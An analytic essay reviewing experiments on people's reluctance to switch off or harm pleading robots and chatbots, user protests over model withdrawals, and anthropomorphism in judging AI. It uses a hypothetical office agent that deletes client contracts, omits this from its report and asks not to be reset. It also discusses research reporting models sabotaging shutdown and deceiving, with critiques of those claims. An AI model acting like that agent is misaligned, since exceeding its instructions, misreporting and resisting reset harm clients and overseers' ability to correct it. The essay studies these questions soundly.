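| They did not want to act against its will | 6 | Neither, unless they meant that they would feel guilty |
| They had a free choice | 3 | Neither |
| They wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 | Could be either |
| They were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 | Both |
| Its objection surprised them | 1 | Emotional, but barely a reason |

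The largest category of reasons is plainly emotional, though it includes other considerations too. One young man explained that a good human does not put anything or anyone in a position to feel fear. He was describing both his sympathy for the robot and the kind of person he wanted to be.

Respect for the robot's wishes is harder to classify. A person can decline to read a friend's diary because the friend would not want it, without predicting any damage or feeling any particular emotion. Some of the six may have treated the robot in this way. At least one of them linked his respect to his feelings, saying he would have felt guilty. For the rest, a researcher would have to ask whether they would still have complied if they had felt nothing, and whether they thought the robot had wishes at all.

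Having a free choice explains why participants could leave the robot on, but not why anyone preferred to. Whether curiosity is a practical reason depends on its purpose. For a student at the end of an experiment it is closer to entertainment, but an engineer might keep a faulty agent running for an hour to find out what it does, which would be practical. The fear of doing something wrong is partly a feeling and partly a worry about consequences, since one of the participants who gave this reason was not sure how to operate the robot.

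No category concerns usefulness or cost, and nobody seems to have worried about the data that the computer was supposedly saving. This doesn't show that emotion keeps machines on and practical thinking turns them off, because Horstmann and colleagues did not publish the reasons they collected from the 71 of 85 people who switched the robot off. Some of these people may have felt as sorry as the eight who refused, but still pressed the button.

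Many participants may have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), they rated how the announcement had sounded at 2.9 on average, with a wide spread. People may obey because they assume the experimenter knows what is safe (a practical reason), because refusing is embarrassing (an emotional one), or because they feel bound by having agreed to take part.

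People can pity a robot and still obey an instruction to harm it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bartneck and others repeated one of Stanley Milgram's studies with a robot. Milgram's participants had to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the new version, every participant gave the robot the maximum shock, compared with 40% in the matching study with a human learner. Yet they showed compassion for the robot and were visibly uncomfortable. In another study, everyone followed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. Similarly, if a director told an office manager to delete an agent, her compliance would reveal little about what she felt or thought.

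### Giving up money to spare a chatbot

Participants in the German study gave up nothing by sparing the robot, but those in Allen and Caviola (2025), a study first released as *Reluctance to Harm AI*, had to forgo a small reward to spare an AI. The 394 participants, recruited online, played three rounds of an economic game with ChatGPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to present itself as able to suffer. In each round, participants could "harm" the AI for the reward or refrain. The program responded to harm with a long, vivid description of pain and pleas for it to stop, and expressed gratitude and relief when participants refrained.

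In a game described in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025), participants harmed an AI 1.8 times on average, whereas someone who cared only about money would have done so three times. Their restraint was not due to the program convincing them that it could suffer. Most regarded its expressions of pain as pretence, and participants rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 before the game and 15.1 afterwards, on a scale where 100 meant a capacity comparable to a human's.

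In a later version of the study, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 US participants played with a newer model, GPT-4o, and harmed it in an average of 1.4 of the three rounds. They became less willing to harm it as the game went on. Women and older people were more reluctant, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were less reluctant. The average was lower than before, but both the model and the sample had changed, so the drop doesn't show that public sympathy for AI has grown. The average also doesn't show how many people never harmed the AI or how many did so in every round.

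The reasons in this study differ from the pity reported in Germany. According to Caviola, participants said that harming the AI was "just wrong", or linked it to bad character and a tendency to harm others. The worry that cruelty to a chatbot might carry over to people is practical because it concerns consequences. "Just wrong" is a moral judgment given without a reason, and it could express disgust, a principle or both. The concern with character resembles the young man's remark about what a good human does.

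Participants in this game decided whether to cause what looked like suffering, and the program kept running whatever they chose, so their decision differed from one about shutdown. Somebody who refuses to hurt a chatbot for a few cents might not object to switching it off, especially if that would end the apparent pain.

### How the machine goes down

People's feelings about a shutdown also depend on what it looks like. The robotic arm in the experiment by Oberlender and Erel had no face or voice and made no objection. Each of 40 students sorted screws in front of it for about two minutes, then a researcher asked them to press the power switch to "prevent overheating". For half, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the others, it slowly folded in on itself before the power went off.

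When asked to describe the experience, 17 of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse used negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", and one called it tragic. Only three of the 20 who saw it fold up used negative terms, and most of the others said something like "going to sleep". Eighteen of the 20 who saw the collapse thought the movement needed redesigning, and their suggestions closely resembled the folding motion, which they had not seen.

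The students who saw the folding motion also rated the arm as more alive than the other students did (3.1 against 2.7 on a five-point scale) and somewhat more likeable. Yet they found it less upsetting to turn off, apparently because the motion suggested sleep, from which living creatures wake up. This fits poorly with the theory that people dislike switching off a machine more when it seems more alive. The researchers warn that participants may have said what they thought was expected, and the interviews took place immediately afterwards, before any feelings could fade.

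The distress came after the students pressed the button, so it cannot explain why they pressed it. They had also been given a practical reason to press it, the danger of overheating, and there is no sign in the experiment that any of them resisted. But the distress could affect what they do next time. It also suggests that a designer could make a shutdown easier or harder to carry out without changing the danger or the machine's usefulness.

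### What reluctance does to a decision

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much difference such feelings could make. Suppose that a machine will cause harm with probability *p* if it stays on, that the harm would be a loss of *L* = 1,000, and that stopping the machine would mean a loss of *C* = 20 in work. A purely practical judge stops the machine when the expected loss from leaving it on, *p* × *L*, is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, or 2%.

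A reluctant judge knows the same facts but would feel guilty about stopping the machine, and would give up 30 to avoid that guilt. He adds this amount, *E*, to the cost of stopping, *C*, so he stops the machine only when *p* is greater than (*C* + *E*)/*L*. That raises his threshold to 50/1,000, or 5%.

If the chance of harm is 1%, both leave the machine on, and if it is 10%, both stop it, though he may take longer. They disagree only between 2% and 5%. At 3%, leaving the machine on has an expected loss of 30, while stopping it has a loss of 20, so his reluctance adds an average loss of 10. This added loss approaches 30 as the chance of harm nears 5%, but can't go higher because he also stops the machine beyond that point.

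Feelings can also lower the threshold. Someone who would get satisfaction or relief worth 15 from stopping a machine that frightens or angers them would stop it at a danger of only 0.5%. If pausing the machine causes a loss of 5 and upsets nobody, both judges would pause it at 0.5%, even though they disagree about switching it off. If other copies of the program would cause half of the expected harm anyway, stopping this one prevents only the other half, so the thresholds double to 4% and 10%.

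The experiments tested people's reluctance only against weak reasons to switch the machine off. Nao posed no danger, so switching it off had almost no practical benefit. The reluctance of the 13 people who spared it outweighed a very weak reason to press the button, perhaps just habit or a wish to be cooperative. We can't tell from their choice whether they would have spared a robot that had a 10% chance of hurting someone. In the chatbot game, each refusal shows that the participant's reluctance outweighed the reward, but the reward was small.

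The reluctant judge may not be making a mistake. If he is the only person at risk, he may reasonably take his own guilt into account, as he would a headache. The case is different when the harm would fall on others, such as clients whose contracts an agent might delete, because he is then endangering them to spare himself a bad feeling. *E* also has a moral version. Someone who believes that the machine might suffer, or that its wishes deserve respect, would have the same higher threshold as someone who is merely squeamish, and researchers could not tell the two apart from a record of when each of them acted.

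### Losing a system that worked

Outside the laboratory, the clearest protests against withdrawing an AI have been over systems that users thought were working well. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o, presenting the change as technical progress. Thousands of people protested within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. The withdrawal was therefore reversible, unlike the permanent deletion that some protesters described.

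*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the protest's hashtag. About 13% described a practical dependence on GPT-4o. For example, one user called the model a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. About twice as many (27%) expressed an attachment to it, often in the language of friendship and bereavement. Nearly half of the posts that described practical dependence also expressed attachment (6% of all posts).

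In other complaints, which fit neither category, users said that the company had taken away a choice that was theirs to make. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention rights, consent or fair treatment (28% against 15%), but were not reliably more likely to express grief. Just over half of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", included claims about rights. These complaints resemble the respect for the robot's wishes in the German experiment, but the users were demanding respect for their own wishes.

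The percentages apply only to the protest and can't be generalised to ChatGPT's users or the wider public. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with the change had little reason to use the hashtag. Lai also points out that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

People react similarly to losing dedicated companion chatbots. For *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) used a language model to search more than 300,000 posts in five Reddit forums for accounts of losing a companion, and analysed about 800 posts closely. The losses ranged from a user deleting an app to a company changing the underlying model. Users who gave their companion a personal name and spoke of it as a partner usually described heartbreak, while those who treated it as a service complained about inconvenience.

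Many of these users thought of the companion as separate from the company's technology, so they could see it as an innocent party that the company was damaging. Some tried to move its "essence" to another service by copying chat logs and descriptions of its character. If a firm shuts down a well-liked agent, users might similarly blame the firm and defend the agent.

People also coped differently depending on whether they thought the loss was final. Those who believed they could get the companion back often kept trying to repair it, sometimes for a long time and in obvious distress. Those who saw the loss as permanent were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Reversible measures such as a pause preserve evidence and leave room to correct a mistake, but they might prolong the distress of people attached to the system. The study cannot establish that they do, because people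 who hold on to hope may have been more attached to begin with.

People sometimes shut down a system despite a strong attachment to it. One married man uninstalled an app in which he had played a prince with a loyal female knight, because he was spending more and more time in that world and thinking about it constantly. He knew that she was only lines of code and still felt broken afterwards, but the harm he foresaw from continuing outweighed the pain of quitting. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people who ended the relationship themselves showed greater closure, although their summary table also lists repeated attempts at repair for this group.

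For a company, users' grief is a consequence of the decision, like lost sales, which makes it different from an employee's guilt about pressing a button. A practical manager would therefore count it in *C*, the cost of stopping. So OpenAI may have restored GPT-4o for practical reasons, even if many of the people who asked for it were grieving.

### Do the stated reasons explain the choice?

People may not know why they did something, or may prefer a flattering explanation. The German experiment offers a partial check on the reasons they gave, because participants were randomly assigned to hear the robot object or not. Only one of the 42 people who heard no objection left the robot on, compared with 13 of the 43 who heard one, so the objection probably accounts for most of those 13 refusals.

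That supports the people who cited the robot's fear or its wishes. It counts against free choice as a full explanation, since everyone in the groups whose robot did not object had the same choice, and nearly all of them switched it off. Uncertainty about how to operate the robot was also present in all the groups. At most, free choice and uncertainty swayed people who were already hesitating because of the plea.

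The experiment can't show which part of the plea mattered. In two sentences, the robot expressed a wish, claimed to be afraid, surprised its listener and hinted that it might not come back on. Because that hint is practical information, a cautious student might have left the robot on to avoid breaking expensive equipment, and later remembered mainly how the plea made them feel. To separate these effects, researchers would need one robot that calmly states a preference, one that sounds frightened without asking for anything, and one that only warns it might not restart properly.

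In the chatbot game, by contrast, people held back even though they denied that the program could feel much. One explanation is Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's media equation, the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines that show a few human cues, such as speech, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. On this account, a participant who says "it was just wrong" is expressing a habitual reaction.

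But the participants' restraint may have been more deliberate than that. They rated the AI's capacity to suffer as low but not zero, and someone who thinks an AI might suffer a little could give up a small reward as a precaution, without feeling much pity. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by offering a larger reward and recording each person's beliefs about whether the AI can suffer. Caution would not easily explain why a participant who was certain that the AI could not suffer still refused a substantial sum. But even this participant might be protecting their self-image as a decent person rather than acting out of pity.

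### Machines that had done nothing wrong

Neither the robots and chatbots in these experiments nor the pleading home robot in the Zagreb experiment had misbehaved, so the reluctance researchers found was to switch off or hurt an innocent machine.

The iCat came closest to behaving badly. In one version it gave poor advice and insisted on its turn, much like the pushy and incompetent behaviour that people complained about in interviews on AI's faults. Participants switched this version off about three times as fast as the clever and agreeable one. This hints that bad behaviour makes people more willing to switch a machine off. However, rudeness in a game endangers nobody, and the difference could equally mean that good behaviour makes people more reluctant.

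One withdrawal outside the laboratory was a response to a serious harm. A fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, which had failed to recognise warning signs, and a lawsuit alleges that the platform's design encouraged emotional dependency. The company later banned users under 18 from open-ended chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell", so people can evidently be distressed by a withdrawal even when there is a good safety reason for it. In these users' view, however, their companions had done nothing to them, so their reaction doesn't show how people judge a system they know has misbehaved.

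Misbehaviour would also change what an objection means. Nao's plea gave people no reason to think the robot was dangerous. Suppose instead that the office agent that deleted forty contracts asks the manager not to reset it, because it would lose its notes on where the files went. That is a practical reason, and it may be true. But the agent has already left the contracts out of one report, and its objection may be a sign that it will resist being stopped.

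The plea can therefore make the manager both more reluctant to stop the agent and more suspicious of it. Guilt might raise her threshold for stopping it from 2% to 5%, as in the calculation, but if the plea also raises her estimate of the danger from 3% to 6%, she will still stop it. The experiments measured only the reluctance, because participants had no reason to suspect the machines. The manager could also pause the agent and copy its notes before deciding about the reset, an option participants did not have with the iCat's dial or Nao's off button.

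## Does seeing an AI as human-like make people spare it or condemn it?

The robots and chatbots that people hesitated to switch off or hurt had pleaded, claimed to be afraid or described pain. They seemed human because they seemed to feel. An AI that breaks its instructions and omits this from its report seems human instead because it appears to plan and decide for itself. In the 2007 survey that distinguished perceived experience (the capacity to feel) from perceived agency (the capacity to plan and act), respondents' reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with experience, and their wish to punish it correlated mainly with agency.

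This suggests that seeing an AI as human-like could affect people's judgements in two ways. Perceiving it as able to feel (experience) would make them want to protect it, while perceiving it as able to plan and act (agency) would make them blame it for harm and fear what it will do next.

Suppose two people at the firm hear about the agent that deleted forty contracts. One has chatted with the agent for months and thinks it gets anxious about mistakes, so she dislikes the idea of erasing its memory. The other has read the logs, in which the agent weighs up which folders to clear, and he wants it stopped because he thinks it knew what it was doing. Both see the agent as human-like. If researchers asked only how human-like it seemed, these opposite reactions could cancel out, making human-likeness appear to have no effect.

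### An assistant that decides and an assistant that feels

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two impressions in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses. They use "autonomy" for the capacity to govern oneself and "sentience" for the capacity to sense and feel, which are close to agency and experience.

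Every participant read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Corion was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, and when a cool breeze entered the room, it stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and was happy for the rest of the day. In every version, Corion's boss then told it that it was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general, such as whether AIs deserve respect, whether fairness applies to them, whether they may harm people and whether there should be bans on advanced AI.

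One experiment, with 254 people, varied only Corion's autonomy. Those who read about the autonomous Corion saw AI as more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). This means that a randomly chosen person from the autonomy group would rate AI as more harmful than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Autonomy had a larger effect on how inclined people were to say that AIs deserve decent treatment, which it also increased (*d* = 0.44, or about 62% of the time).

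A matching experiment with 256 people varied only the AI's sentience. Sentience raised perceived harm (0.32), support for bans (0.30) and agreement that fairness applies to AI (0.26). Its effect on decent treatment (0.24) narrowly missed statistical significance.

Sentience frightened people about as much as autonomy did, which seems to count against the two routes. But participants inferred each trait from the other. Reading that Corion was autonomous raised their ratings of its sentience by about 30 points out of 100, and reading that it was sentient raised their ratings of its autonomy by about 37. People who feared the sentient Corion may therefore have feared the autonomy they assumed it had.

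The remaining two experiments addressed this by giving every participant information about both capacities. The table shows the share of variance each capacity accounted for.

| View of AI in general | Autonomy (741 people) | Autonomy (1,451 people) | Sentience (741 people) | Sentience (1,451 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs deserve decent treatment | 1% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Fairness applies to AIs | No clear effect | 1% | 2% | 2% |
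| AIs may harm people | 1% | 0.3% | No effect | No effect |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | No effect | No effect | 1% (less support) | No effect |

Once participants knew about both capacities, only autonomy raised fear, as the second route predicts. The evidence fits the first route less well, because autonomy also made people more protective. In the largest experiment, participants gave more moral consideration to a Corion with either capacity than to one with neither, and having both did not reliably increase it further. A machine's capacity to decide may therefore make people both more considerate towards it and more suspicious of it.

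All of these effects on attitudes are small. Pauketat and colleagues report a much larger average effect across the four experiments (0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy), but that average includes ratings of Corion's mind, which the texts largely determined.

People who saw AI as more harmful were more likely to favour bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). But describing Corion as autonomous made readers more afraid of AI without increasing their support for bans in any of the three experiments that tested this.

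Corion is not a close match for an AI that has misbehaved. The worst it did was take the blame for an unspecified mistake, and the boss who makes it work late may seem to be the one at fault. The researchers did not ask whether Corion deserved the blame or whether anyone should stop it, so the experiments test the second route's claim about fear but not its claim about blame.

### The home robot with an unknown defect

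In their Zagreb experiment, Hromatko and colleagues asked participants directly about deactivating a home robot with a defect that might have been dangerous. The robot pleaded by appealing to its shared history with the participant.

Participants rated how willing they would be to deactivate the robot and how much discomfort they would feel if they did. They then filled in three questionnaires, on anthropomorphic tendency, empathy and systemizing, which is a liking for analysing how things work, such as wanting to know a phone's exact specifications before buying it. This table also gives shares of variance.

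| Characteristic | Willingness to deactivate | Expected discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger anthropomorphic tendency | Lower (4.0%) | Higher (3.5%) |
| Stronger systemizing | Higher (1.7%) | Lower (1.7%) |
| More empathy | No clear effect (0.2%) | Higher (1.5%) |
| Being a woman | Higher (1.5%) | No clear effect (0.1%) |
| The robot's appearance | No clear effect (0.6%) | No clear effect by itself (1.0%) |

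Most participants seem to have been fairly sure that they would deactivate the robot. Average willingness was about 8.4 out of 10 and average discomfort just under 4, according to a rough calculation from the sums of squares that Hromatko and colleagues published. The effect of anthropomorphic tendency is so small that even people with the highest possible score would average above 6 for willingness, still on the side of deactivating. Individual answers varied widely, so some people did refuse, but participants differed mainly in whether they were certain about deactivating the robot or had some doubts.

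The Croatian participants were more willing to switch the machine off than the German experiment might suggest, where 30% of people left a pleading robot on. This may be because the German robot was harmless, and reluctance should matter less when leaving a machine on is risky. But the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Most importantly, the Croatian participants only imagined pressing the button.

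People who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire expected to feel worse about deactivating the robot but were no less willing to do it. Hromatko and colleagues suggest that people can feel this discomfort without letting it override their practical aims. Another possible explanation is that the questionnaire is a poor measure of sympathy for robots, since it asks about dealing with other people, for instance whether one can predict how someone will feel.

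Women's greater willingness is surprising because the researchers expected women to score higher on both empathy and anthropomorphism. The analysis compared women and men with the same scores on all three questionnaires, so it does not show how they differ without that adjustment.

The researchers interpret reluctance to deactivate the robot as an evolutionary mismatch, in which mental habits that helped our ancestors deal with other people misfire with robots. They call deactivation objectively safer, and it was safer, but refusing was not necessarily a mistake. The defect might have been trivial, and the reset was certain to destroy something the owner might value for good practical reasons, such as what the robot had learned about the household. The researchers did not ask participants why they answered as they did, and their experiment cannot test an account of how human psychology evolved.

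The study also cannot show which route explains the result, because the questionnaire measured a general habit of seeing minds in things, and participants did not rate how much this particular robot could feel or plan. Participants also answered the questionnaires after the scenario, so their decisions might have influenced their scores. Someone who had just refused to reset a pleading robot, for example, might have rated machines as more conscious to be consistent.

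The team used a snowball sample, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know, and psychology students did some of the recruiting for course credit. The average age was about 31, and just over half of the participants had a degree. The estimate of 8.4 therefore describes these participants, not the Croatian public. Friends and relatives also tend to think alike, so 519 linked participants provide less information than 519 strangers would, and the statistical tests may somewhat overstate the certainty of the results. Comparisons between the six faces are still fair because the team assigned participants to them at random.

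Because this robot had not misbehaved, the experiment could show only whether anthropomorphism makes people more likely to spare a robot. If the robot had already injured someone, people who anthropomorphise strongly might instead be more likely to condemn it.

### Faces and bodies

The robot's face did not change the decision in the Zagreb study, and it affected expected discomfort only in combination with the robot's gender. Both men and women expected to feel worst about deactivating the male robot that looked fully human. Hromatko and colleagues had tested faces on 100 other people and chosen one set that looked human, one that people took for human about half the time, and one with visible metal, lights and sensors. Looks may still matter, because even the most robotic face may have looked unlike today's robots, as the researchers acknowledge.

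Appearance may have more influence on blame. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, told participants about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless somebody switched it to a side rail, where it would kill one. The decision-maker was a repairman, a repair robot or an AI without a body. The text about the robot was always the same, but some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one.

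The first experiment had 633 participants. Those who read a neutral description blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing (47.9 against 27.8), but blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing (31.4 against 24.0). They judged the humanoid robot much like the human, blaming it about ten points more for switching the train than for doing nothing. The pattern disappeared when the text emphasised the single miner who would die.

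Malle and colleagues infer that people expect a mechanical robot to calculate coldly and hold a human-looking one to human standards, but the evidence is shaky. The direct comparison of the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment with 941 people did not reproduce the pattern, since participants blamed every agent more for acting. In a third experiment, with 423 people, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot returned but was not significant (p = 0.08). The researchers think the effect is real but small.

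The drawings also did not make people blame the humanoid robot more in general. If they had any effect, it was on which choice people blamed. Between 23% and 36% of participants in each experiment rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent, often because they denied that it could be a moral agent or held its programmers responsible. Such people may not condemn a machine for having greater agency, however human it looks. The dilemma also offered good reasons for either choice, unlike a case where an agent deletes files it was ordered to keep.

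A robot's body affects people's reactions more clearly when the robot is the victim. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed each of 201 people one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the others, people laughed at, kicked and pushed a simple two-legged robot or a humanoid one. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports average anger ratings of 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Viewers of the two-legged robot also reported more guilt than viewers of the spider, and face-analysis software detected more anger in them than in either of the other groups.

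The type of robot accounted for about 8% of the variance in self-reported anger, which is large compared with the other effects of appearance. But the videos also differed in how people mistreated the robots. Several viewers thought that tearing off a robot's legs one at a time was an engineering test, whereas laughing at a robot while kicking it looks like bullying. A fairer test would show people mistreating all three robots in the same way.

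The two papers almost certainly describe the same people, although the 2026 paper cites the 2025 one among previous research that agrees with it. Both report 201 participants, including 107 men and 93 women, with an average age of 43.60 and a standard deviation of 11.86. The average anger score, its spread and the statistical test of how human the robots seemed are also identical. The papers should therefore count as one experiment analysed twice, not as independent confirmation of each other. The earlier paper adds the facial analysis and ratings of eeriness, and the later one adds participants' moral outlook.

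Participants' written comments give some support to the idea that people want to protect a robot when they think it can feel. Those who saw no problem with the treatment of the spider often said that it was not alive or had no feelings. One wrote that it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Some who saw the human-like robots said they would support legal protection if robots became sentient. People on both sides thus treated the capacity to feel as a reason for protection.

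Other reasons had little to do with the robot's mind. Many viewers condemned the attackers' character. One, worried about the consequences for people but also visibly uncomfortable, asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Others objected to wasting an expensive machine. Among participants who gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than to care and fairness, roughly 40% of those who had watched a human-like robot supported some kind of protection. Within this group, those who had watched the spider robot mostly opposed protection and treated the robot as property.

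People's anger on behalf of a mistreated robot doesn't show how they would judge a robot that had done wrong. Viewers who felt sorry for the humanoid because people kicked it for fun might feel differently if it had just broken somebody's arm.

### A car called Alina

Giving a machine a name is a simpler way to make it seem human. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, asked 755 people in an online panel to judge unavoidable road accidents. In each accident, either the person in the vehicle died or between one and five pedestrians did. One group read about a human driver and another about an autonomous vehicle. A third group read that an intelligent driving system called "Alina" controlled the vehicle, and after that the text referred to the system only by name.

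On a scale from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable), the human driver's actions averaged 3.39, those of the vehicle named Alina 3.11, and those of the unnamed vehicle 2.86. The name closed nearly half of the gap between machine and human, though it accounted for only about 1% of the variance in ratings. It raised ratings both when the car sacrificed its passenger and when it sacrificed the pedestrians.

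This result doesn't fit well with a simple version of the second route. Calling the car Alina presumably made it seem more like someone making a decision, and people judged that decision more kindly. One explanation is that people hold a human-like car to the standard they would apply to a person. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people find it relatively easy to imagine themselves as a human driver facing the conflict. They may judge a car with a name somewhat more kindly for the same reason.

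In the bank-hacking experiments, by contrast, people blamed a human more than an AI for the same crime. If people judge a more human-like machine more as they would judge a human, giving an AI a name should reduce blame for an unavoidable crash but increase it for a deliberate theft. People judged the humanoid robot in the mine much as they judged the repairman, which fits this idea, as does Zhang and colleagues' finding that people judge a machine with greater capacities more like a human. None of these experiments tested the idea directly, but researchers could do so by giving the bank-hacking AI a name and seeing whether people blame it more.

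The idea implies that people who see the office agent as human-like will judge it roughly as they would a clerk. They might forgive a clerk for misunderstanding which folder to clear, but would probably judge the clerk more harshly for then leaving the mistake out of a report.

### Neutral words and human words

In their briefing-text experiment, Hou and colleagues changed only how articles described AI. According to the human-like version of one passage about large language models, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The neutral version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

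The researchers concluded that the wording made little or no difference to most opinions. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can distinguish evidence that wording does nothing from a lack of evidence. When they combined the texts about language models and recommendation systems, the data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

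The results are less decisive on the opinions that matter most after an AI misbehaves. For language models alone, the data were inconclusive on people's views about how responsible the AI itself is for harm and whether humans may lose control. The packet of articles warning of catastrophe made people gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but its effect on worries about loss of control was also inconclusive. A single reading may be too little to change that opinion, however the text is worded.

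The harms in the questions could also be quite mild, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI in order of responsibility, which is a coarse measure. A participant could go from assigning the AI almost none of the responsibility to assigning it a third and still rank it last.

Using human terms in a report on misbehaviour usually changes what the report claims, not just its style. "The AI concealed the deletion" is a claim about the agent's intent, whereas "the summary omitted the deletion" is not. The wording experiment kept the content of its texts the same, so it provides little evidence about the effect of such changes.

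### When researchers say that an AI schemes

Researchers who study misbehaving AI write that language models deceive, scheme or try to preserve themselves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that their findings often do not justify these words, and compares this research with earlier attempts to teach apes language.

One of its examples is a paper whose title claims that language models often "know" when someone is evaluating them. The researchers gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Correct answers show that a model can sort transcripts when asked, but not that it is aware of being evaluated during a test. In another example, a model acting as an assistant for a fictional electric vehicle maker failed to mention a request, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. The office agent's summary is similarly ambiguous. It left out the folder that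 had held the contracts, which could be the result of deception or of a badly designed summary.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) review the methods of what they call anthropomorphic misalignment research. One study they discuss reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow shutdown, and connected this with self-preservation. A later investigation found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. The difference matters to a manager deciding what to do about such a system, because clearer instructions may fix behaviour that comes from ambiguity and task incentives, but would be a poor safeguard against a system that is really trying to stay on.

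Measurement adds to the uncertainty. Many studies use a second language model to judge whether answers are misaligned, meaning at odds with what developers intend. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers under different settings, the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge classed 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. If researchers found a similar rate after training a model on harmful material, they would need to show that the material's harmfulness, not just its oddity, caused the result.

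The critics do not want to ban human terms. Gupta and colleagues say the framing is not invalid, but ask that the evidence match the claim. A researcher who claims that a model gave a false answer needs a record of its behaviour. To claim that an internal goal caused the answer, the researcher has to examine or change what happens inside the model and rule out simpler causes such as role-play.

*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends describing agents in human terms because doing so helps predict their behaviour. It relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains what something does by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The paper argues that an observer who watches the first half of an agent's work and attributes a goal to it can forecast the second half far better than without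 assuming a goal. It does not claim that the agent has human mental states, and it concedes that models' written reasoning fluctuates so much that it is often hard to tell whether an agent held a specific belief or acted intentionally.

Prediction is a reasonable test, but it is harder to pass than finding a human word that fits what has already happened. Suppose one engineer thinks the office agent was hiding the deletion, and another thinks its summary simply leaves out folders that no longer exist. Both explanations fit the misleading summary, but they lead to different predictions. If the agent was hiding the deletion, it should give a false answer when the manager asks about the contracts, and perhaps alter the logs. If the summary simply leaves out missing folders, the agent should answer correctly, and the summary should also omit any other folder that disappears, even one the manager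 ordered the agent to delete.

The engineers can run both tests on a copy of the agent that has no access to real files. Until they do, writing that the agent "omitted" the deletion is safer than writing that it "concealed" it. "Concealed" implies that the agent can plan, which may make readers fear it more and blame it more readily, though no experiment described here has compared the two words in a report on a real incident. If the tests show that the agent lies when asked, the firm has a good reason to use "concealed", whether or not anyone thinks the agent has a mind.

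## Do people want an AI's misbehaviour made public?

If the firm tells its clients nothing, it makes no difference to them whether it writes that its agent "concealed" or "omitted" the deletion. The firm has reasons to tell them and reasons to keep quiet, and some of these reasons can be practical for one person and emotional for another.

| Reason | How it applies to the deleted contracts | Practical or emotional? |
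|---|---|---|
| For: warning those affected | Clients can look for their own copies before they need them | Practical |
| For: learning | Other firms that use the same agent can check which files it can delete | Practical |
| For: accountability | Clients and regulators can make the firm answer for the loss | Practical if it makes firms more careful, emotional if it satisfies anger |
| For: a right to know | The contracts concern the clients, so the firm owes them the truth | Neither, because it is a principle |
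| Against: helping imitators | A detailed account could show others how to make an agent delete files | Practical |
| Against: alarm | Clients may panic and give up safe uses of AI | Practical, or emotional if the manager dreads their anger |
| Against: reputation | Clients may leave | Practical for the firm, though shame can play a part |
| Against: an unfinished inquiry | The first account may be wrong | Practical |

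Outsiders get most of the benefits of disclosure, while the firm bears most of the harm. So a manager who considers only the firm's interests will disclose less than its clients would like, even if she feels no shame or fear.

Some of the objections are about how much to disclose, or when. The firm can leave out the technical steps an imitator would need and still tell clients that their contracts are gone. It can also send a short warning before it knows everything that happened. Suppose each of the forty clients has a 1% chance per day of urgently needing its contract. If the firm investigates for two weeks before telling anyone, about five clients will have needed a contract without knowing it was missing. A warning on the first day might needlessly worry some clients whose contracts turn out to be safe, but that is usually a smaller harm.

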